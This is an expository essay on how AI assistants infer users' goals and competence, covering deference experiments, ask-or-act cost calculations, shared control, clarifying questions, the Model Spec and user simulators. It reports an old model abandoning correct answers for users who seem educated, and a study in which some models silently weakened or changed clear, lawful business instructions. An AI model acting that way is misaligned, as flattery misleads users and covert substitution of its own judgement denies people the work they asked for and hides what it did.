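A model given little information about a user may make up the rest. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional people and set the models tasks such as choosing a gift or describing the person's flat. Another model, whose judgments closely matched a human checker's, then classified the claims in the answers, counting a claim as unsupported if it was a stereotype or had no basis in the three facts.

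Across the 12 models, the share of claims that were unsupported ranged from 35% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 49%. GPT-5.5's share was 39%. These rates are partly due to the tasks, since describing a stranger's flat from three facts requires inventing something. The rate ranged from 27% to 59% depending on the task. It was also higher for people who fitted a stereotype (45%) than for people who defied one (37%), perhaps because gaps are easier to fill for a familiar type.

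A stored guess that someone is a beginner could do lasting damage. Sun and colleagues didn't study estimates of expertise, but in their small pilot, the five models that added new inferences fastest removed at most 5% of their earlier ones over eight rounds of conversation. The models were instructed to preserve what they had stored, and there were only two fictional users, so this may not be typical. Because people learn, a sensible precaution would be to store the evidence, such as "asked how to hide a column in March", instead of the label "beginner".

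### Deferring to apparent education

An assistant's judgements about users can also affect whose corrections it accepts. *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* reports an experiment with an old model, Llama-2-13b-chat. The model's internal activity contains a rough estimate of the user's education, which researchers can raise or lower directly. In each of 1,000 school maths problems, the model answered correctly, and the user then insisted on a wrong answer without giving a reason. In a follow-up, the model was wrong and the user was right.

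| Estimate of the user | Accepted a wrong correction | Accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards "educated" | 97% | 99.5% |
| Left alone | 62% | 86% |
| Pushed towards "uneducated" | 39% | 64% |

An equally strong push in a random direction made no difference, so the change in apparent education seems to be the cause.

One reader replied that this could be good behaviour, because a coding assistant should back down when a skilled programmer says it is wrong and hold firm against someone who has no idea what the code does. The figures partly support this. Assuming the original answer stands whenever a correction is rejected, the "educated" setting produces more right answers than the "uneducated" one if users are right in more than about 62% of their objections. An expert who objects to a weak model's answer may well be right that often.

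The post's author answers that the problem was simple arithmetic, which the model could have checked. It seems not to have, since its replies were shortest in the condition where it gave in most. The table also shows that whether a correction was right made little difference when the user seemed educated. The model was then only 2.5 points more likely to accept a right correction than a wrong one, compared with 24 points when the estimate was left alone. General education is also a poor guide to expertise, since a history graduate may know nothing about depreciation.

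An experiment could separate reasonable deference from prejudice by varying three things independently: whether the user is right, the user's score on a test of the subject, and superficial signs such as fluent English or a mention of university. If deference is reasonable, it should depend on the test score, and the superficial signs should make no difference once the assistant knows that score. Deference should also make the final answers more accurate than treating everyone alike would. The assistant is responding to status if it gives more weight to a history graduate's objection about depreciation than to one from a bookkeeper who left school at 16.

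The same experiment should include questions that the assistant can check and questions that it can't. A user's expertise might reasonably affect how readily the assistant rechecks a sum, but the result of that check should be the same for everyone. An accountant's word deserves more weight on matters the assistant can't check from the file, such as whether her firm still uses a particular total. None of this would excuse the results that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found, because their users only asked a question and made no claim that a model could defer to.

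## Deciding whether to act, ask or correct

After a press of Delete, an assistant can let the deletion stand, hide the column instead, or ask the user which they want. The choice depends on how likely each goal is and on what an error would cost:

Expected cost of an action = Σ P(goal | behaviour) × cost of the action under that goal

Suppose the penalty is 10 for acting on the wrong goal, zero for acting on the right one, and 2 for asking, because it interrupts the user. The table shows the formula's results for the probabilities the earlier models gave after one press.

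| Model of the users | Belief in "hidden" | Cost of deleting | Cost of hiding | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All practised (β = 4) | 0.14 | 1.4 | 8.6 | Delete |
| All newcomers (β = 1) | 0.77 | 7.7 | 2.3 | Ask |
| Half of each | 0.60 | 6.0 | 4.0 | Ask |

With these penalties, the assistant should ask whenever it is less than 80% sure of the user's goal. The model tuned to experts assigns 86% probability to one goal, so the assistant proceeds without asking. Overestimating the user's competence therefore makes the assistant misread the keypress and leaves it too confident to ask the question that would expose the error.

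In the earlier count of 2,000 users, 429 pressed Delete and 258 of those wanted the column hidden. Letting every deletion stand would produce a total loss of 2,580. Asking all 429 would reduce that to 858, provided everyone answered correctly. An assistant that knew each person's true β would let practised users' deletions stand, for a loss of 160 from the 16 it misread, and would ask the 315 newcomers, for a loss of 630 and a total of 790. In this example, being willing to ask reduces the loss by 1,722, and knowing everyone's competence reduces it by only another 68. If questions are little trouble and people can answer them, avoiding overconfidence matters more for an assistant than estimating competence precisely.

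Erasing figures that someone needed is usually a worse error than hiding a column that someone wanted gone. If the loss from wrongly hiding the column were only 3, the expected loss from hiding it in the mixed population would be 0.40 × 3 = 1.2, which is less than the loss from asking a question. The assistant should then hide the column and tell the user how to delete it.

### The Lumière project

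Microsoft researchers worked on this decision in the 1990s. In *The Lumière Project*, Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998) began by testing how well people could make it. They gave users with different levels of competence a set of tasks in Excel and told them that an experimental help system would track their work and sometimes guess how to help. The advice actually came from experts in another room, who could see the users' screens but didn't know what the tasks were.

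The experts could identify users' goals, but they found it hard and were usually unsure about both the goal and whether help would be useful. Sometimes they recognised a goal only after some confusion. Bad advice was harmful because users took it seriously, even though they knew the system was experimental, and tried the features the advice described. The experts then took this as a sign that they had guessed right and gave more of the same advice, which led the user further astray.

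An assistant that learns from how people respond to it can read too much into a user following its suggestion. Suppose 80% of users try a suggested feature when it fits their goal, and 50% try it when it doesn't. Seeing someone try it should multiply the odds that the feature fits their goal by only 1.6. An assistant that assumed only 5% would try it when it doesn't fit would multiply those odds by 16. Novices are presumably the most likely to follow advice that doesn't fit, because they have less basis for rejecting it.

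With practice, the experts offered advice less readily, broke it into small steps and phrased it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then..."). Conditional advice is a useful middle course between acting and asking because it states the assumed goal, and a user with a different goal can ignore it without replying.

Horvitz and colleagues then built a Bayesian model for the same job. In it, a user's goals and competence together determine what help they need, and that need affects what they do. Their experience with software and the help they have already received affect their competence. The system looked for signs of trouble such as searching through several menus, pausing after a burst of activity, undoing an action, or closing a dialog box without using it. None of these signs is conclusive, since a user may pause because they are stuck or because the phone rang, so the model included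 distraction as another possible explanation.

The prototype for Excel covered about 40 problems. It gave recent actions more weight than old ones, and it could adjust its timing measurements to each user's working speed, so that a slow worker's normal rhythm didn't look like a series of pauses. It also recorded the user's competence based on the tasks they had completed and the help topics they had read. Users could also state their own level.

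The principle behind the design was expected utility, which weighs benefits by their probability as well as costs. If help is worth B to a user who needs it and an unneeded interruption costs C, the system should offer help when:

P(needs help) × B > (1 − P(needs help)) × C

For B = 3 and C = 1, the probability must be above 0.25. The prototype mostly let users set the threshold themselves with a control like a volume knob, although the researchers also tried calculating it from benefits and drawbacks. If the user ignored an offer of help, the window showed a brief apology and disappeared.

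The paper gives no figures for how often the prototype guessed right or whether it saved anyone time, so it is better evidence that the problem is hard than that the solution works. The version released to the public, the Office Assistant in Office 97, was also much simpler. Remembered for its animated paperclip, it covered thousands of goals but considered only a few recent actions. It did not model the user's competence or keep a profile, and it did not use the prototype's calculation of when to offer help. Users saw the results of its inference only when they asked.

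### Sharing control with a robot

A spreadsheet assistant can wait for an answer, but a robot arm that someone is steering with a joystick has to move in one direction or another many times a second. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy-Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, describe assistance as a mixture of two commands:

Executed command = (1 − α) × user's command + α × robot's command

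The robot predicts which object the user is reaching for and works out how it would get there itself. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much control the robot takes. To predict the goal, the robot compares the user's path with an efficient one:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−extra cost)

The extra cost is the total cost of the path so far and the best possible finish, minus the cost of the best path from the start. This is the Boltzmann formula applied to a whole path, with β set to 1.

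Under this scheme, the less skilled the user, the more often the robot will take over because it has mistaken an error for the user's intention. Suppose someone reaching for the left of two cups overshoots to the right, so that the path has an extra cost of 3 for the left cup and 1 for the right cup. If both cups were equally likely beforehand, the robot now assigns a probability of 88% to the right cup, or 73% if β = 0.5. If it sets α equal to its confidence, here 0.88, and the user pushes left at 10 centimetres a second to correct the error while the robot's own command is to go right at the same speed, the arm will move right at 7.6 centimetres a second.

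Dragan and Srinivasa had people operate a robot arm with timid and aggressive assistance, on easy and hard tasks, with correct and incorrect predictions. They concluded that the right amount of assistance varies between individuals and depends on the context, including the robot's confidence in itself and in the user.

Blending also has a weakness when the robot is unsure, since it either commits to its best guess or gives little help. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, instead choose the action with the lowest expected cost across all the possible goals:

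Robot's action = the action that minimises Σ P(goal | history) × cost of reaching the goal after that action

If the two cups stand side by side at the far end of a table, the robot can help move the arm toward them without knowing which one the user wants. A spreadsheet assistant can also help without knowing the user's goal by first saving a copy of the figures.

An exact solution would also account for what each possible action could teach the robot about the goal, but that takes too long to compute. Javdani and colleagues therefore assume that the robot will know the goal after its next step. Under this assumption, the robot never has a reason to ask, because it expects to learn the goal anyway. The approximation is fair when the user is steering continuously, but poor for an assistant that receives a single vague sentence.

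In their user study, people finished tasks faster and with less input than with blending, but opinions were mixed because some disliked giving up control for speed. Assistance doesn't have to take away control of the goal. In Reddy and colleagues' Lunar Lander study, the assistance corrected players' steering but let them choose the destination, and they felt more strongly that the craft did what they intended. People may object less to help with steering than to a robot that picks the destination.

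### Questions that novices can answer

The calculation at the start of this section assumed that everyone answers correctly, but a novice may not understand the question. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) studied a closely related problem, in which a robot has to ask a bystander for help. In a browser game, 62 people played the robot and wrote requests. Another 178 people tried to carry them out by driving the robot, connecting its parts or fetching an object.

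"Experts" in this study saw reference information, such as labels on the parts or a guide to the controls, and "novices" did not. The groups differed in the information they had, not in their ability, and the novices rated themselves slightly more familiar with robots than the experts did. The study therefore isolates the effect of missing knowledge, though real beginners may differ from experts in other ways.

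For the 321 requests that both kinds of listener attempted, experts succeeded 76.9% of the time and novices 60.1%. Within each task, the gap was largest for requests that left out a mapping (what a term refers to, or what movement a key produces). This pattern was clearest in the repair task, where the parts had invented names such as "Vornak".

| How the request identified the parts | Expert success | Novice success |
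|---|---|---|
| By name only | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| By name and appearance | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| By appearance only | 85.7% | 68.8% |

People chose their own wording, and only 19 requests used names alone, so the table doesn't prove that adding a description causes success. But experts did well with those 19, so the requests can't have been bad in general. The novices had no way to find out what a Vornak was, but they could learn the rooms' names by walking in. When they had to fetch an object from another room, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

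The human writers knew what their listeners might lack, but their requests still worked better for experts than for novices. The same was true of 24 requests written by GPT-5.6 Sol and two Claude models, which had success rates of 73.9% for experts and 57.5% for novices. The researchers also tested two automatic methods for choosing among the human requests. The first picked requests that stated the relevant facts, and these worked for 87.5% of experts but only 25.0% of novices. The second used a general model of which requests succeed, and its choices worked for 62.5% of each group. Each method chose just eight requests, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that a method can close the gap partly by lowering the success rate for experts.

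Listeners couldn't ask for clarification, but an assistant's users usually can. Even so, a clarifying question has the same problem as these requests. A newcomer who thinks that deleting a column only removes it from view will answer yes to "Do you want to delete column C?" Suppose that half of the users who want the column hidden would say yes for this reason, and that everyone who wants it deleted would also say yes. In the mixed population, the assistant would wrongly delete the column 0.60 × 0.5 = 30% of the time. The expected loss from asking would be 2 for the question plus 3 for wrong deletions, or 5, compared with 4 for hiding the column without asking. With these numbers, the question is worth asking only if fewer than a third of the users who want the column hidden misunderstand it.

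A better question describes the results, such as "Should the figures stay in the file but not appear on the printout, or should they be deleted permanently?" The user then only has to recognise the right outcome, as in the comparisons that Ghosal and colleagues' participants answered so reliably, and doesn't need to know what the program calls it.

### Users who haven't decided what they want

Some users can't answer even a well-worded question because they have no settled goal yet. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a personal essay with "a unique tone" but doesn't know what kind of tone when the assistant asks. After reading one draft that is too emotional and then another that is too distant, the user realises they want an essay that is restrained but still reveals something personal.

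The user's replies are vague because the user is still forming the goal that a request would serve, not because the user lacks competence. An assistant that treated the replies as errors would lower β and learn nothing. It needs to show the user some possibilities instead.

Kim and colleagues trained models to do this with a simulated user whose wishes form a tree. The user might start out wanting a poem about an animal, then discover that it wants the poem to be about a pet, and then about a cat. It can mention only the wishes it has discovered. It discovers a more specific wish when the assistant suggests it or produces a draft that satisfies it. Several near misses can also reveal it. The model earns one point for each new discovery and loses up to one point for a long reply.

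Instructions alone gave mixed results when models were told to help users discover their wishes. Llama-3.1-8B responded mainly with clarifying questions, and its discovery score on drawing tasks fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Qwen3-8B offered concrete options, and its score on creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. Training raised that score to 45.2%. These results partly reflect the simulator's design, which prevents simulated users from answering open questions about wishes they haven't discovered. The simulator therefore can't show how often real people are unable to answer such questions.

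In a study with 75 real participants, 84% of those who used the trained model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the instructed one. If the three groups were equal in size, the gap between 84% and 80% is one person. Participants' comments were more informative. Some felt that the trained model had anticipated what they were thinking. Others found the options overwhelming, and one complained that the model had removed an idea when asked to adjust it.

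Offering options also lets the assistant influence what people end up wanting. The simulator rules this out by assumption, because its users can discover only wishes already in the tree. A novice who doesn't know what else is possible may settle for one of three designs on the screen, whereas a designer can reject all three. At a minimum, the assistant should offer options that differ in ways that matter and make it easy to say that none is right.

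### Goals that users leave out

Other users know what they want but leave part of it out of their request. In an example from *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum and expects to walk past certain landmarks. The assistant plans a journey by metro. The tourist didn't mention the landmarks because they didn't know about the metro and thought every route went past those landmarks.

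The method looks for such omissions by considering what the user might believe about the task. For each possible set of beliefs, it finds the steps that would seem unavoidable and treats them as candidates for hidden subgoals. The assistant then checks whether a single plan can include all of them. If so, it can carry out that plan without asking anything. Otherwise, it first asks about any candidates it can't achieve at all, then about those it can't achieve together. It stops asking once it has a plan that is sure to work or knows that none exists.

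In simulated mazes on a four-by-four grid, the method needed an average of 2.0 to 3.3 questions, depending on the type of maze, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for an assistant that asked about every candidate. On eight-by-eight grids, it needed about 3.2 in each type, while the other assistant needed about 11.6 in three of the four. The researchers ran only three trials per setting, so some of the smaller differences could be chance. The simulated users always answered correctly. The researchers assume that real people can recognise a subgoal when someone names it, even if they couldn't have listed it themselves. That seems reasonable, but they haven't tested it with real people.

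An assistant needs to ask only when the answer would change what it does. Someone who asks for a column to be deleted may assume that the program keeps old versions of the file. If the assistant can save a copy first, it doesn't need to find out whether the user is assuming this. But if the column contains personal data that the firm has to erase, a copy would defeat the purpose, so the assistant has to ask.

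### OpenAI's guidance for its models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI introduced the latest version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It organises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and calls for models to use good judgement when their instructions don't address a situation. A new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should help a model understand what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. He also thought that many of the new examples had answers too obvious to help with hard cases.

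The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* set out how an assistant should handle unclear requests. The assistant should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, but should never pursue goals that the user hasn't stated or clearly implied. When the intent is unclear, it should give an answer that works under several readings or make a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. If it can take actions, it should try to minimise irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. If the user seems to have made a mistake, such as leaving out the word "not", it should lean towards asking for confirmation before doing anything with serious consequences.

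In one of the examples, which closely resembles the deleted column, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The recommended reply offers to show a list of the newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. This fits the expected-cost calculation, since an email archived by mistake is easy to recover.

OpenAI also recognised that asking questions has drawbacks. Too many requests for confirmation can teach people to approve everything automatically, and the assistant learns nothing from an automatic yes. The assistant should therefore avoid trivial questions and assume by default that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being". This is a sensible prior, but it works against skilled people who want something unusual unless the assistant gives enough weight to what they say. It also concerns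 people's goals and not their competence, so a model can't use it to judge how likely a given user is to have made a mistake.

Models may not meet these aims. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent.

### Correcting an error or respecting a choice

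Models sometimes correct instructions without being asked. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 clear and lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. It counted how often a model weakened or changed an instruction without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, with Gemini 4 Neon the highest at 13.8%. For the two Claude models, the rate was highest in legal work, at 70.8%.

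When challenged about 65 of these changes, Claude said in 75.4% of cases that it had substituted its own judgement. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but the changes themselves are documented. Someone who negotiated an unusual payment term knows why it is there, but a model given only the term may treat it as an error.

When a request looks like a mistake, following it and adding a note can be better than silently correcting it. There is a case for correction, since many users make mistakes and a novice may not know enough to spot one. But suppose a user asks for a contract that gives a customer 90 days to pay, when the firm normally allows 30, and that 30% of such requests are errors. If a wrong contract counts as a loss of 10, silently changing it to 30 days has an expected loss of 7, and silently following the instruction has an expected loss of 3. If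 reading a note adds a loss of 0.5 and one in five of the mistaken users overlooks it, following the instruction with a note about the difference has an expected loss of 0.5 + 0.06 × 10 = 1.1.

For users who overlook the note 80% of the time, the loss rises to 2.9, so stopping to ask, with a loss of 2, is better. An estimate of competence can help the assistant decide how prominently to raise a possible error. Silent correction has a lower loss than silent compliance only when more than half of the requests are mistakes. Even then, it leaves the people who meant what they wrote with a contract they didn't ask for and may not check. It also denies novices the chance to learn what they got wrong.

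The assistant should normally follow the user's answer, even when the user is a beginner. A beginner's first request is more likely to be a mistake, but an unusual goal is still the user's own. If a beginner understands that hiding the column would keep the figures and still wants them gone, the assistant should delete them.

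## Testing an assistant across the range of competence

An assistant can make good decisions for most of its users and still misjudge beginners, and its average results won't show this. To detect the problem, developers need to compare the assistant's results for people of different competence on the same tasks.

### A test with known goals

The experimenters would first measure competence with tests, since Kostric and colleagues found that self-ratings matched test scores only weakly. Each participant could take a bookkeeping quiz, do some calibration tasks in the spreadsheet program, and write instructions that a stranger then tries to follow. Separate scores would distinguish an accountant who is new to the program from a trainee who knows its shortcuts. The assistant under test should play no part at this stage, because people it often misreads would then be scored as incompetent.

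Participants then receive tasks whose goals the experimenters have chosen. Pictures are safer than written instructions, which would give participants words to copy, as the exam questions did for Li and colleagues' novices. A participant might see one picture of the page they have to print and another of how the file should look when a colleague opens it next week. If column C is missing only from the page, the goal is to hide it, and if it is missing from the file too, the goal is to delete it.

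Every group should get the same mix of goals, with enough examples of each rare goal to score it separately. If nine tasks in ten called for hiding the column, an assistant that always guessed "hide" would be right 90% of the time in every group but wrong about every user who wanted to delete it.

While the participant works, a copy of the assistant receives the same information and gives a probability for each goal. The participant never sees these probabilities, so they can't affect the session. The experimenters also record what the assistant does and asks, because its behaviour may not match its stated confidence. For each group, they report how often the goal rated most probable was the true one, how confident the assistant was, and how many questions it asked. Repeating the test with the competence scores in the assistant's instructions would show how much worse it performs without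 them.

Goals with many parts need a finer score than right or wrong. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, tested assistants on plans for websites. They wrote a detailed list of requirements based on a real website and treated it as the user's goal, but the assistant received only a short request, such as one for a recipe-sharing platform. Its score was the share of the requirements that its plan met. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.36 with free conversation and 0.55 with a series of small multiple-choice questions, which users could also answer with "don't know". A language model played the user, so the experiments are more useful as an example of how to score such a test than as evidence of how real novices would do.

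The table shows invented results for 1,000 spreadsheet tasks.

| Invented figures | Tasks | Right goal | Average confidence | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised users | 700 | 95% | 93% | 0.2 |
| Intermediate users | 200 | 85% | 91% | 0.3 |
| Novices | 100 | 45% | 90% | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 88% | 92% | 0.2 |

Overall, this assistant looks good and only slightly overconfident. With novices, it is wrong more often than right, yet it is 90% confident, so it is unlikely to ask them anything. Its average score also depends on the share of tasks each group does. If novices did half the tasks and practised users 30%, the same assistant would score 68%.

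Small groups can't support such conclusions. An accuracy of 70% would be uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way with 100 novices doing one task each, and by roughly 40 with five, as in Li and colleagues' exam.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Recruiting and testing hundreds of people is slow, and developers would have to do it again for each new version of an assistant, so they usually have a language model play the user. A user simulator is cheap, can repeat a task exactly, and has a known goal because the developer writes it into the instructions. But Bean and colleagues' simulated patients predicted real people's performance poorly, and studies of customer service have found similar problems.

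Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using τ-bench, a common test of customer-service agents. Each task gives a customer a goal, such as returning an order or booking a flight. The agent has to follow the company's rules and make the right changes to a database. Normally a language model plays the customer. The researchers gave the same 165 tasks to 451 people and 31 simulators, all dealing with the same agent.

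Their User-Sim Index measures how closely a simulator resembles people, on a scale from 0 to 100. It is the average of six scores. Four cover conversation: style, how much information users give at a time, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react when things go wrong. The others compare the agent's success rates and the users' ratings of the agent with those from real people. The conversation scores come from the rates of particular behaviours:

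Score = 100 × 2 × the smaller rate / (simulator's rate + people's rate)

For example, 15.3% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 100 × 30.6 / 64.3 = 48. Short messages made up 29.0% of people's messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's, for a score of 7.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an index of 76.0. Comparing groups of participants with one another gave 92.7, so ordinary variation between people accounts for only part of the gap.

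The simulators were too orderly. A real customer might start by asking for help with a return and giving only the name Sarah, while a simulator would give a full name, email address, order number and date. Simulators also complained less when something went wrong and more often suggested another approach. This made the agent's job easier, and it succeeded in up to 77.8% of tasks with simulators, compared with 63.6% with people.

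They were also too positive. When GPT-5.1 and people rated the same conversations, GPT-5.1 scored the agent's human-likeness higher by 55% of the rating scale and its overall performance higher by 18%, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

τ-bench's automatic check often disagreed with the participants too. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the check counted as failures. They thought it had failed, or only partly succeeded, in 33% of those that the check counted as successes. Some of these customers may have missed an error in their order. Still, anyone running a test with known goals should make sure that the scoring accepts every result that would satisfy the user.

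Another weakness of the index for testing competence is that it compares averages across all users. A simulator that always behaved like a typical customer could therefore score well without ever resembling a novice or an expert.

Better instructions may not fix this. In a small experiment, the researchers used their findings to write a more realistic persona for GPT-5-mini. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *SimulatorArena* (2025) had more success with detailed user profiles, which made simulated messages more like real ones and the simulators' judgements of assistants closer to people's.

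### Which people a simulator resembles

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench's retail tasks to compare simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points, from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer could mistake a change of that size for an improvement in the agent.

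For the comparison with people, the researchers ran each task five times with a simulated customer and picked three tasks at each level of success, from zero successes to five. Simulation underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with the simulated customer but succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants. It overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks, where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer and 39.0% of the time with US participants.

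The selection of tasks may explain part of the underestimate. An agent with a true success rate of 15% will fail five times in a row 44% of the time, so some tasks probably looked harder than they were. Chance is less likely to explain the overestimate. The average success rate across all the retail tasks was about 68%, so repeating the tasks that scored 60% would, if anything, tend to produce a higher figure.

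The size of the error also varied between groups. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34. Its last column gives the difference between real and simulated success rates, averaged across difficulty levels.

| Participants | Agent's success with people | Average error of simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
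| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The differences in success between countries could be due to chance, but the difference between the two American dialects was clearer. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

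Dialect and country are separate from competence. A customer may know exactly how to return an order and explain it clearly in her own dialect, but the agent may misunderstand her. The dialect gap remained after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI, though they didn't measure people's skill at the tasks. A test should therefore include novices and experts from each language group, so that nobody mistakes an agent's trouble with a dialect for the user's lack of skill.

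Simulated customers also made fewer errors. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and judged the user alone responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those in simulation. A test with simulated users therefore contains fewer of the errors that make goals hard to infer.

### Simulators built to make novice errors

A simulated novice has to make the errors that real novices make, so developers can't just ask the simulator for more errors. Older simulated students followed wrong rules that researchers had to write by hand. Language models need less preparation, but their training has already given them knowledge that the novice is supposed to lack. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the competence paradox.

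Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated pupils that teachers use for practice. They collected cases where a pupil showed knowledge or reasoning beyond its assigned level, then tested whether the same teacher's question would make this happen again. In a subtraction exercise, GPT-5.3 exceeded the pupil's level in 62% of cases when it saw the question alone, and in 70% to 90% when it saw the question as part of a conversation, depending on how the researchers presented the conversation. They chose cases that had gone wrong before, so these rates don't show how common the problem is. But they suggest that testing a simulated novice with isolated questions will make it look more faithful to its assigned level than it is.

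Validation is more convincing when it compares simulated students with real ones. *HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this with the science section of Brazil's national school exam, dividing the real students into thirds by their results. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

| | Weakest third | Middle third | Strongest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | 22% | 39% | 61% |
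| Language model playing each student | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| HACHIMI-II | 15% | 39% | 68% |

The role-playing model had each student's record but played nearly the same student every time. Its scores could be too low as well as too high. On a set of third-grade maths questions, it scored about 49% for every group, while the real groups scored from 74% to 93%.

HACHIMI-II has the model predict what a particular student will do next instead of role-playing the student. The model uses the student's earlier answers to estimate what they know and where they are likely to go wrong, then writes an answer that fits the prediction. One real student expanded 3(n − 4) as 3n − 4, the bracket error in Rafferty and Griffiths' algebra model. All the role-playing methods expanded it correctly, but HACHIMI-II made the same error as the student.

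In two collections of tutoring conversations, HACHIMI-II reproduced 31.5% and 56.5% of real errors, compared with 17.2% and 11.0% for the best role-playing method. A simulated error counted if it matched the real one in three broad categories. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) required the same specific error. On the first of those collections, prompted models reproduced it in about 1% to 3% of cases, and models fine-tuned on real students' messages did so in 5% to 8%. Even a good simulator may therefore match a novice's general level without reproducing the particular mistake.

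Simulated users can also look realistic to an expert and still make different mistakes from real users. Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, showed two annotators a mixture of real and simulated beginners' programs. The annotators took 83.7% of the simulated programs for human work, but the study doesn't report how often they recognised real students' programs, so they may have answered "human" most of the time. The annotators also rated the simulated errors as more plausible than the real ones (4.27 against 3.78 on a five-point scale). The simulated programs mostly contained one textbook mistake, partly because the researchers had asked for exactly one. Real programs more often had several faults or a wrong approach, and the simulated errors were least like real ones on the problems that students found hardest.

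Training simulators on individual records can make them more accurate. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on pooled records from many learners and then on each learner's own. In chess, these simulators predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4, which had only a description of the player and some earlier games. A model given only the player's rating reached 45%, so most of this accuracy doesn't depend on the player's own records.

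StudentSim also measures how often a simulated student reaches the correct answer after reading a tutor's explanation. In chess, the simulated student did so 91% of the time. A simulator gets the highest score by answering correctly after every explanation, but a real novice may not understand them all, so a simulator with a perfect score would be useless for finding explanations that confuse beginners.

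Simulated novices can also differ from simulated experts in more than skill. In a cooking task in *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), the novice has low skill and high trust in the assistant, while the expert has high skill and low trust. If an assistant does worse with the novice, either the low skill or the high trust could be the reason. One of the simulators in *Clarify User Expertise* avoids this problem by varying personality and decision-making style among users at the same level of expertise.

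### Assistants trained on simulated users

Developers also use simulators to train assistants, so an unrealistic simulator can affect the assistant as well as the test. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model told to act as a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

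The researchers then had 283 people work on a piece of writing with two assistants at a time and choose the better reply at each turn. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58.1% of the time over the untrained one and 57.3% of the time over the one trained with the role-playing simulator.

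Testing with the role-playing simulator would not have revealed this difference. With it, both trained assistants scored about 88 out of 100, up from 68 before training. With a simulator fine-tuned on other real conversations, which neither assistant had encountered in training, the role-play-trained assistant scored 73 and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 83. Adding real opening messages and personas to the role-playing simulator produced better assistants, but not as good as those trained with the fine-tuned one. Using a larger model helped the fine-tuned simulator but not the role-playing one.

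Yang and colleagues found a similar advantage when they trained a chess tutor. Experts found no misleading factual errors in 90.5% of its advice when StudentSim played the student during training, compared with 71.6% when GPT-5.4 did. However, the training with StudentSim also penalised false statements about the board, so the better simulator may explain only part of the gain.

Neither study compared novices with experts. WildChat doesn't record users' competence, so a simulator trained on it will mostly imitate whoever wrote the most messages. An assistant trained with that simulator could please more people on average and still fail beginners. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then checking whether the ranking holds with real people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Developers who care about beginners would have to repeat that check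 at each level of competence, since the ranking may differ between novices and experts.
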